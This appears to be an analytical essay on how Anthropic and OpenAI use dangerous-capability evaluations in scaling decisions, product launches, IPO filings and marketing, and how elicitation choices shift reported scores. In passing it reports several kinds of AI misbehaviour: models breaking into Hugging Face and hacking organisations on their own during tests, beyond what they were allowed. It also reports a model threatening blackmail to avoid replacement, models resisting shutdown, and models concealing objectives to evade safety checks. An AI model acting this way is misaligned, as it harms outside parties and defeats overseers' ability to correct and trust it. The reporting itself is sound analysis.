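Companies usually use a new model internally before they sell it. In early 2026, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This is a documented case of a company requiring testing before internal use, although the review concerned the model's behavior more than its capabilities.

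OpenAI provides the clearest account of a strong model changing a company's plans. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product Codex, on the months when only OpenAI had its Astra model. Sottiaux called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in that period. Productivity rose so much that the company moved some plans forward by six months. The experience of working with the model changed the plans, and Sottiaux did not mention a dangerous-capability evaluation.

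In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its "automated research intern" milestone. The company can now give a model a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and steer the model as it works. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much researchers use the models, not how much more they achieve.

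OpenAI had publicly set this milestone in October 2025. Its Preparedness Framework describes a similar ability, a capable research assistant for every researcher, as grounds for stronger security. The company was therefore working towards a level of ability close to one that its own safety policy treats as dangerous.

No public record shows a company deciding to train a stronger model, or to use a new one in its research, because of a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. A high score could encourage either decision, since executives receive the results and a model that can do research might help them build the next one faster. But executives also have their engineers' daily experience, ordinary benchmarks and sales figures, which may be better guides to whether another training run will be profitable. A dangerous-capability evaluation probably matters more as a possible reason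 to stop than as a reason to go ahead.

### The delay of November 2026

The public evidence suggests that research results push scaling decisions towards slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei proposed giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but did not propose halting training.

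On 30 November, along with the pause on releases, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve weight security and alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

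The other measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full commitment. Under its wording, safety researchers can use the model immediately. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait at all leading companies, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

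No rule in the Responsible Scaling Policy required either measure. Amodei described the training delay as proactive and did not attribute it to a test result. It is still reasonable to suspect a connection, because the announcement came less than three weeks after Anthropic decided that it had crossed the automated-research threshold, and Amodei had already named faster progress as a reason to slow down.

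How much the measures delay dangerous capabilities depends on what researchers do in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, using the group's mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. If Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks but continued its other research, the median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

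That is far less than six weeks because the company's researchers can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the next model will benefit from them when pretraining starts. If pretraining were the main obstacle to dangerous capabilities, the estimate would be much higher. Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months, and called six weeks "very substantial." Both can be right, since Anthropic may lose much of its lead while the date when somebody builds a dangerous model hardly changes. The estimate also doesn't cover the delay's stated purpose, which is security. Six weeks of security work could make the weights much harder to steal even if the model arrives almost as soon.

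The 14-day wait has a larger effect in these projections because it recurs with every generation. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. In both cases, researchers spend the wait working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

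Häggström, who thinks the 14-day wait is far too short, supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and extreme capabilities. Six such waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one, which it would not. All these estimates fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September to have for progress on alignment.

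Both modelled estimates rest on the same assumptions about how strongly AI speeds up research, so they are not independent. They may also make the policy look more effective than it would be. Lifland's projection for a 60-to-90-day rule assumes that the rule would apply to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company decides which ones do. It could therefore improve a model in small steps and apply the waiting period to only a few of them.

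Lifland still welcomes the wait, partly as practice for a longer one, but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could bring great benefits. Amodei also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

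### Results as forecasts

A company can't test a model before deciding whether to train it, so it has to predict what the model will be able to do. Anthropic's forecasts also go beyond its own next model. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that the company's forecast of powerful systems draws on unpublished tests by its Frontier Red Team.

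Clark's statement shows that dangerous-capability results were used in forecasting. Such a forecast would naturally influence how many chips a company orders and how many people it hires, but this is an inference, and nobody outside the company can see how much the tests mattered. If they did matter, the Frontier Red Team was helping to plan the company's growth as well as looking for dangers.

Developers can also use pretraining loss for forecasting, which involves no dangerous tasks. It measures how well a model predicts text, with lower loss meaning better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Under his proposal, no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

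Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack or do research. Developers would still need to test for those abilities directly.

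Like Anthropic's 2023 promise, Pachocki's proposal would use a measurement to stop training until safeguards caught up, but rivals would accept the same limit. That would remove Anthropic's main reason for abandoning its commitment, if the companies could verify one another's figures.

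## How do the results reach customers and investors?

Anthropic gave customers and investors a lot of information about its models' dangers in 2026. Its April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview focused largely on the model's hacking ability, and in November the company sold shares to the public for the first time.

### Danger tests beside ordinary scores

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long. After an introduction, it covers the tests tied to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deal with chemical and biological weapons and automated research. A seven-page chapter on hacking follows. The ordinary benchmarks in coding, science, mathematics and web search start on page 184, after long chapters on the model's behavior and its possible welfare.

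The document reports dangerous capabilities and performance separately, but its abstract discusses them together. The abstract describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, then gives the large increase in capabilities as Anthropic's reason for not releasing the model generally. Within a few lines, a potential customer learns that the model is far better than anything Anthropic sells and is not generally available.

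Anthropic mixed the two kinds of score more freely in its post on Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The post led with CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software from a description. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6. The post later gave results for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real programs. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model specifically to hack, and that the ability had come from general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. On that account, the progress that makes the model a better programmer for customers also makes it a more capable attacker, which is what officials fear.

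OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. The main results table in its launch post listed the model's CyberGym score, 81.8 per cent, alongside results from tests of coding, office work and web research. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, the level at which it requires safeguards. It still sold GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users from the first day, with filters on risky requests, and offered looser filters to defenders it had vetted.

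So the two companies had almost the same score on this test but made very different release decisions. CyberGym covers only known flaws, and Anthropic was more worried by the model's ability to find new ones and turn them into working attacks. But someone comparing the two posts would see 83.1 and 81.8, which looks like a close race between two products. They couldn't tell from either score whether the company regards it as a warning or an achievement.

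### From a warning to a restricted product

The launch partners in Project Glasswing were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The terms limited all of them to defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. That was five times the price of Opus 4.6.

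These terms make sense as a safety measure, because defenders could look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a comparable model, and many of the partners maintain software that billions of people use. The programme also made commercial sense, because security staff at some of the world's largest companies could get used to working with Anthropic's most expensive model while Anthropic paid for most of their usage.

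A shortage of computing power may also have contributed to Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to some fifty organisations. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply, and a large model is easier to provide to fifty organisations than to everyone. Anthropic wrote that it withheld the model "largely" because of its cyber capabilities, which leaves room for other reasons, but there is no direct evidence that a shortage was one of them.

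Anthropic later made restricted access a regular part of its product range, offering Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved users. A finding about what the model could do for an attacker therefore helps Anthropic decide what Fable should block, and can also give a security firm a reason to apply for Mythos.

*Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a letter to investors from Anthropic's founders that accompanied the share offering. The founders mention cyberattacks and biological weapons in one sentence, and in the next they describe the product for managing these dangers, "strict guardrails and trusted access programs" meant to block misuse while allowing good uses.

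Customers do not always like the safeguards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI risk, partly attributes Anthropic's revenue growth of "only" 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 to "data retention issues" with Fable, which Anthropic discusses in the filing. Mowshowitz also cites a strong rival model from OpenAI and several unpopular versions of Claude Opus. How much each factor mattered is unknown.

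### The charge of marketing by fear

In October 2025, well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering to win regulation that would suit it. Sacks was an investor and, at the time, the White House's AI adviser. When Anthropic announced the model, he wrote that the world had to take the cyber threat seriously but that the company had a history of scare tactics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the launch to telling people that you are about to drop a bomb on them and then offering to sell them a shelter. Altman was about to launch a competing model, which gave him a reason to play down the announcement.

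Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objected that Anthropic had announced thousands of serious flaws without giving the information an expert would need to assess the claim. She wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that were not real, how it compared with existing security tools, and how much of the work humans had done.

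Anthropic gave a partial answer in its technical post. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of its unpublished reports, so that it could later prove it had already written them. It also had outside specialists check 198 of the model's reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. This is useful evidence, but it is not the error rate that Khlaaf asked for, and 198 is a small part of the thousands that Anthropic counted.

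The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview and published its own results in April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute also ran the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

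The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. The institute later gave GPT-5.5 the same task, and it completed the attack in two of ten attempts. These results support Anthropic's claim that its model was a real advance in hacking. They also suggest that the model's lead was small and lasted only a few weeks, and that a model of roughly the same ability was soon on general sale with safeguards.

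Software developers had mixed experiences with Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model found in one version of Firefox, compared with 22 it had fixed earlier with help from Opus 4.6. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received a report with only one confirmed flaw, of low severity, and concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Developers had already examined curl with many other tools, so it may have had fewer flaws left to find.

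The security company AISLE tested whether older and smaller models could have found the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. It gave eight models the piece of code that contained one of these flaws, and all eight recognised the problem. But AISLE had already picked out the right code, while Mythos Preview had to search entire programs and then build an attack, which is much harder. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models can spot a flaw than of whether they can do the whole task.

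The danger was therefore real, although outsiders could not check how large it was when Anthropic announced it. Fear may still have helped to sell the model, because even an accurate warning about a powerful product is good advertising for it. Sacks and Altman were describing the announcement's effect as much as its accuracy, and the tests are evidence only about its accuracy.

### What Anthropic told investors

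Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. US law requires this document before a company first sells shares to the public. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic completed the sale on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total.

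Buyers first read about safety in the opening pages, which explain who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders therefore have little power over how the company weighs profit against caution.

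Anthropic presents its commitment to safety as a reason for this unusual structure, but the passages that reporters picked out mostly describe safety as a commercial disadvantage. It could slow progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The founders concede in their letter that guarding against AI's harms is "to some degree in tension" with the incentives of a for-profit company. Amodei was more optimistic in a September essay, arguing that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. Customers who fear that an AI system will leak their data or damage their software have an obvious reason to care about that competition, but less reason to care whether a model could help somebody else make a weapon, unless they fear being blamed for its misuse.

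ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic added that its safeguards are incomplete, and that people have got round them before and may do so again.

This statement in the prospectus sounds more alarming than the Mythos Preview system card, in which Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". The two are compatible, because the prospectus describes what the models can do and the card describes the risk that remains after safeguards. Readers of the card can look up the trials behind the judgement, but the prospectus statement gives investors no score or threshold.

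Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that this is because the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. An investor can reasonably read this as a business risk, since a company that cannot tell whether a model is safe may have to delay it or sell something harmful.

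Testing can also create liabilities. Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's contracts with outside evaluators expose the company to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties. An evaluator might insist on this because a model could do damage during a test that a small non-profit could not pay for. According to ABC News, Anthropic has said that its models hacked three organisations on their own during tests.

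Some findings from tests of the models' behavior reached investors as warnings. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report in The Register that the filing covers the possibility of models blackmailing people or resisting shutdown. Anthropic had described such behavior in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In a staged scenario, that model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The scenario tested the model's propensities rather than its capabilities, but the result also went from an evaluation to a system card to a document for investors.

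### Automated research as a business plan

Automated research is the dangerous capability that matters most to Anthropic's future as a business. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company's "core business plan" is to use AI to build better AI, which Anthropic calls closing the loop. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

The filing also describes the plan's dangers. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If a model with bad aims did this work, it could put weaknesses into the company's systems or the next model. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a further warning that a flaw in today's models could pass into later ones and grow with each generation, in ways staff might struggle to detect.

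Carpenter, a political blogger who thinks the prospectus hides its alarming content behind euphemisms, also quotes its admission that Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its own development until after it has happened. In November the company decided under its safety framework that it had met its automated-research threshold, and investors received that conclusion as news about the business. Some may have welcomed it, since the company had told them that its success depended on automating research.

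Investors may also have been the first to hear about a delay. EconoTimes reported on 19 November that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to make its weights harder to steal. This is probably the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. If so, the prospectus disclosed it at least eleven days before he did.

The disclosure also shows how quickly Anthropic's position was changing. Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later it had slowed down alone, but only by a few weeks.

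### How much did Anthropic tell them about catastrophe?

By one count, Anthropic devoted 69,800 words, about 30 per cent of the filing, to risks to investors. In the passage that attracted the most attention, it wrote that without adequate safeguards, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News and Nolan treated the amount and content of these warnings as extraordinary for a company selling shares.

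Mowshowitz had the opposite reaction. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In the key sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised", Anthropic reports the worries of others, including some of its employees, without stating its own. The wording seems mild given that Amodei, as Nolan notes, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

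Both reactions are fair. Anthropic's prospectus discusses danger much more than other companies' prospectuses do, but it is restrained compared with what its chief executive, Amodei, says elsewhere. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible while still claiming a great mission, which would explain why the tone differs so much from Amodei's essays.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects to the filing's purpose, not its tone, because a prospectus covers harm only where it might cost the company money. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, helped assemble a register of 103 AI risks, which includes the cases of people wrongly accused by a fraud algorithm and a doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI. He proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" for everyone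 its products affect.

Anthropic already publishes something like this for catastrophic harm in its Risk Reports and system cards, so the prospectus adds little to what the public could already read about dangerous capabilities. Its main contribution is that the company had to make these statements under much stricter legal rules.

### Liability for a prospectus and for a launch post

A shareholder who loses money can sue over a false claim in a launch post or a registration statement, but the suit is much easier to win if the claim was in the registration statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers registration statements, while launch posts usually fall under Rule 10b-5, a general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities.

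| | Registration statement (Section 11) | Launch post (Rule 10b-5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the shareholder must show | The document contained an important false statement or left out an important fact | The same kind of falsehood, and also that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, that the shareholder relied on it, and that it caused the loss |
| Who may have to pay | The company, its directors, those who signed, the banks that sold the shares, and experts who agreed to be named | Whoever made the statement |
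| Who can sue | People who can trace their shares to that registration statement | People who bought or sold shares at a price the statement affected |

The law firm Bracewell (2023) describes Section 11 as effectively imposing strict liability. Directors and banks can avoid liability if they made a reasonable investigation, but the company cannot, so an honest mistake about what a model can do could still cost it money. The National Law Review contrasts this with Rule 10b-5, under which the shareholder has to prove the company's state of mind.

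The requirement to trace shares weakens Section 11 in practice. As Coffee and Mitts (2025) explain in *Can Section 11 Be Saved?*, the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed the requirement in 2023, in a case against the software company Slack. It causes little trouble just after an ordinary public offering, when nearly all the shares on the market come from the same registration statement. It becomes a serious obstacle once employees and early investors start selling their shares, because these look identical to the registered ones. Anthropic also sold shares privately at the same time as its public offering, and those could eventually make tracing harder.

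The threat of lawsuits is the main thing that keeps a prospectus accurate, since nobody in government checks that it is true. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it set the price. That allowed the sale to go ahead, but the first page of the prospectus warns that the commission has not judged whether the contents are accurate or adequate.

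This partly explains the tone of the two kinds of document. A company rarely gets into trouble with shareholders for warning too much, so its lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of. They also have to be careful about tense, because American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. That may be why Anthropic wrote that its models "have demonstrated" dangerous abilities, rather than that they might.

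A company has more freedom to boast in a launch post. Courts generally assume that no sensible investor relies on vague praise, though a precise and false test score could still cause legal trouble. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. A shareholder suing over this claim would have to prove both that it was false and that the company knew it was false or ignored the signs. Customers have separate protections. Franzen reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic in October about consumer protection, privacy and the safety of its products, although the filing does not show that the company did anything wrong.

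The two kinds of document can also appear at the same time. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, between filing its registration statement and selling the shares. US rules restrict how a company promotes an offering in that period but allow it to keep publishing ordinary product news for customers. Investors could also read the launch post.

### What investors seem to look at

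Dangerous-capability results are hard to find in what financial analysts wrote about Anthropic. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note from the research firm PitchBook, came out in June, shortly after the company had raised $65 billion privately at a $965 billion valuation. Its headings cover the state of the business, what the prospectus would have to show to justify that valuation, and the race with other companies to sell shares.

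Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, picked out five points from the filing for investors. They concern Anthropic's huge cash reserves, how long its growth can last, shareholders' lack of control, how far the filing describes the company's future, and slower growth as the AI coding boom ends. None of the five headings is about danger or benchmarks. Carpenter read a 121-page primer that lists 24 risks to investors, but he singles out the founders' control.

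Investors seem to care about test results mainly because the results affect sales. Franzen reports that customers who pay by use provided 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many had made no long-term commitment. They can move to a rival within days if its model is better. A score that persuades them to stay will therefore quite soon affect revenue, which is what the analysts discuss.

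Anthropic needs that revenue badly because its commitments to suppliers last much longer than its customers' commitments to it. By the time of the offering, it had agreed to spend about $900 billion on infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. This gives it a strong reason to advertise what its models do best, including the cybersecurity capabilities that worry its evaluation team.

The warnings did not deter buyers. Anthropic's shares opened 34 per cent above the offering price on 19 November, EconoTimes reports. Investors may have thought the dangers remote, taken them as a sign of how powerful the technology is, or ignored them, as people tend to do with the risk section of a prospectus. We cannot tell which from the price alone.

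### The costs of publicised danger

The charge that Anthropic's warnings are marketing is harder to believe because fear can also hurt its sales. Officials read the announcements as well as customers. From 12 to 30 June 2026, Anthropic was subject to a US export-control order whose stated concern was a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Companies routinely repair weaknesses in their filters, but this one interested export officials because of what the model could do without its safeguards, which Anthropic had measured and published. Anthropic relied on those safeguards to sell a dangerous model to the public, so a single weakness in them could become a matter of national security. A company that had tested less, or kept the results to itself, might have attracted less attention, although officials could also have learned of the danger from their own testers.

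The order lasted less than three weeks, and it is hard to tell what it cost. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter, which began the day after the order ended, was about $17 billion, more than in the first half of the year. Any lasting damage was small compared with that growth. But the order reminded customers who had built their work around the model that a government could step in at short notice.

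Anthropic's longest political dispute had a different cause, the company's refusal to allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After that refusal, President Trump directed federal agencies in February to stop using the technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and that the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

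Anthropic warned investors that this dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute was about which uses Anthropic would permit, and no dangerous-capability evaluation led to it. Any harm should therefore be attributed to Anthropic's public position on safety rather than to publishing test results.

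Publishing the results could cost a company money in lawsuits. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If someone used a Claude model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could cite a system card to show that the company had known what the model could do. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, so insurance might not help much. A company thinking only of its legal position would have good reason to publish less about what its evaluation team finds.

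## Do the different uses distort what is measured?

A company can usually lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation without falsifying anything. Its testers can allow fewer attempts, leave out a useful tool or stop after a day. They can raise the score by putting more work into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Either score is accurate for the conditions of the test, but the company chooses those conditions and is affected by the score.

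### Who wants which number?

When a model is just below a capability threshold, a low score lets the company avoid building filters, tightening security and perhaps postponing the launch, but a high score makes better advertising. Once the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are in place, a higher score causes the company little extra expense or delay until the model approaches the next threshold.

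Suppose a company sets a threshold of 50 solved tasks on a 100-task hacking test. One tester gives the model basic tools and a single attempt at each task, and it solves 42. Another tester spends three weeks improving the prompts and tools and allows ten attempts at each task, and the same model solves 58.

| Who reads the score | Before the safeguards exist | Once they are in place |
|---|---|---|
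| Evaluation team | 58, because attackers may try as hard as the second tester | 58, for the same reason |
| Product manager with a launch date | 42, because it requires no new safeguards | Either |
| Head of research | 42 to avoid new obligations, 58 as a sign of progress | 58 |
| Marketing and investor relations staff | 58 | 58 |

If the company reports 42 everywhere, it can launch on time without new safeguards, but anyone outside who works as hard as the second tester will be able to get the model to perform at 58. If the gap between the two methods stays at 16 points, the next model could score 49 with weak elicitation and 65 with strong elicitation, and still go on sale without the safeguards. If the company reports 58 everywhere, it has to build the safeguards first and can then advertise the score.

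The company gains most by reporting 42 in the system card and 58 in the launch post. It then avoids the safeguards, can advertise the higher figure and can defend both. A careful reader might notice the difference if the two tests have the same name, but probably not if the launch post uses a different selection of tasks.

A company could honestly print 58 in the system card and 42 in the launch post, because a typical customer uses basic tools and tries once. A gap between the two documents is therefore not by itself evidence of distortion. Whether the result is distorted depends on which score the company compares with the threshold. If the threshold is meant to guard against determined attackers, that score should be 58.

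The incentive also differs between companies and between subjects. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so it can freely advertise a high hacking score. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it was already applying its "High" safeguards to biology and hacking, but its models had not reached "High" for AI self-improvement. If incentives shape OpenAI's testing, it probably tried harder to bring out the model's hacking ability than its AI research ability.

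### GPT-5.5 in two documents

OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's hacking ability in both its launch post and its system card, using related sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to find hidden text. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), gives a score of 88.1 per cent on an internal set, compared with 83.7 per cent for GPT-5.4. According to a footnote, this set combines the hardest challenges from the system cards with additional hard ones.

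In the system card, OpenAI used a set of public, professional-level challenges. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, roughly the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. OpenAI showed the result as a chart and described the test as saturated, meaning that the model had little room left to improve on it.

The two results are not directly comparable, because the challenges differ and the footnote does not give the number of attempts. But the advertised figure comes from the harder set, so OpenAI does not seem to have chosen an easy test for its marketing. It probably used the harder set because a saturated test can't show that a new model is better than the old one.

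The number of attempts allowed can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 66.7 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks on the first attempt and 90.5 per cent within five attempts. A company with a threshold of 80 per cent could use either genuine result to place the model below or above it. Both figures also have wide margins of error, of about 16 and 13 percentage points respectively.

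How many attempts a test should allow depends on what an attacker could do. In tests on simulated networks, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if one of 16 trials succeeded, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, OpenAI measured how often single attempts succeeded, reasoning that an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect. It also left out six of the 40 challenges because of technical problems.

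OpenAI also allowed only one attempt in a test of research ability. The model has to find the causes of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the best score of the three models compared, at 5.8 per cent. A single attempt probably understates how useful a model would be, since an engineer with a stalled project could ask it several times.

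This roughly fits the prediction. OpenAI allowed many attempts in most of its hacking tests, where the "High" safeguards already applied, and only one in a research test, where they did not. But the evidence is weak. CVE-Bench is an exception among the hacking tests, and the score on the single-attempt research test, 5.8 per cent, was so low that a few more attempts might not have changed OpenAI's conclusion. On another research test, which used 41 real faults from OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 per cent and was hardly better than its predecessor.

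The choice of tests may matter more than the number of attempts. In its material for customers, OpenAI highlighted GPT-5.5's score of 73.1 per cent on coding tasks that would take a person a median of about 20 hours. It also said that GPT-5.5 and its coding product had helped improve the company's infrastructure, including a change that made text generation more than 20 per cent faster. In the system card, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of matching a good mid-career research engineer, its standard for "High". Both accounts can be true, but a customer who read only the first and a regulator who read only the second would form very different impressions of the model.

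OpenAI also sells GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with much more computing power. The launch post lists Pro's results in a separate column, including 39.6 per cent on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, compared with 35.4 for the ordinary version. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tests Pro separately for safety only where it thinks the difference matters.

The difference between GPT-5.5 and Pro mattered in one biology test. The test covers practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in writing, and experts score 80 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored below that, while Pro scored 81.67 per cent. OpenAI left Pro's score out of the chart and reported it in the text underneath.

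Careless presentation explains this at least as well as an attempt to hide the score. OpenAI was already treating the model as "High" in biology, so beating the experts did not trigger any new safeguards, and hiding the score would have gained the company very little. OpenAI also published the score.

### Weak elicitation and its causes

Evidence that companies have tested their models badly is much stronger than evidence that they have deliberately reported low scores. The clearest case is a 2024 test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the flaws at first. When a Google project gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic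 risks can and cannot do*).

Meta designed the original test, but GPT-4 Turbo belonged to OpenAI. Meta would not have had to pay for that model's safeguards, so a wish to avoid the expense does not explain the low score. It seems more likely that Meta's testers did not know how much better the model could do. Meta may still have welcomed the general finding that language models were poor hackers, since it was publishing the weights of its own models.

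Anthropic had a similar problem with an early test of research ability. On a subset of a benchmark called RE-Bench, it reported scores of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had already obtained 0.51 with the older model on the same tasks. The two teams' different methods therefore produced a gap of 0.30 on the same model, ten times the 0.03 improvement Anthropic measured between models. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's figures would have badly underestimated both models.

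Google DeepMind once reported that a model scored about 0.15 on the company's only test of research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. A company trying to hide what the model could do would have had no reason to recalculate the score.

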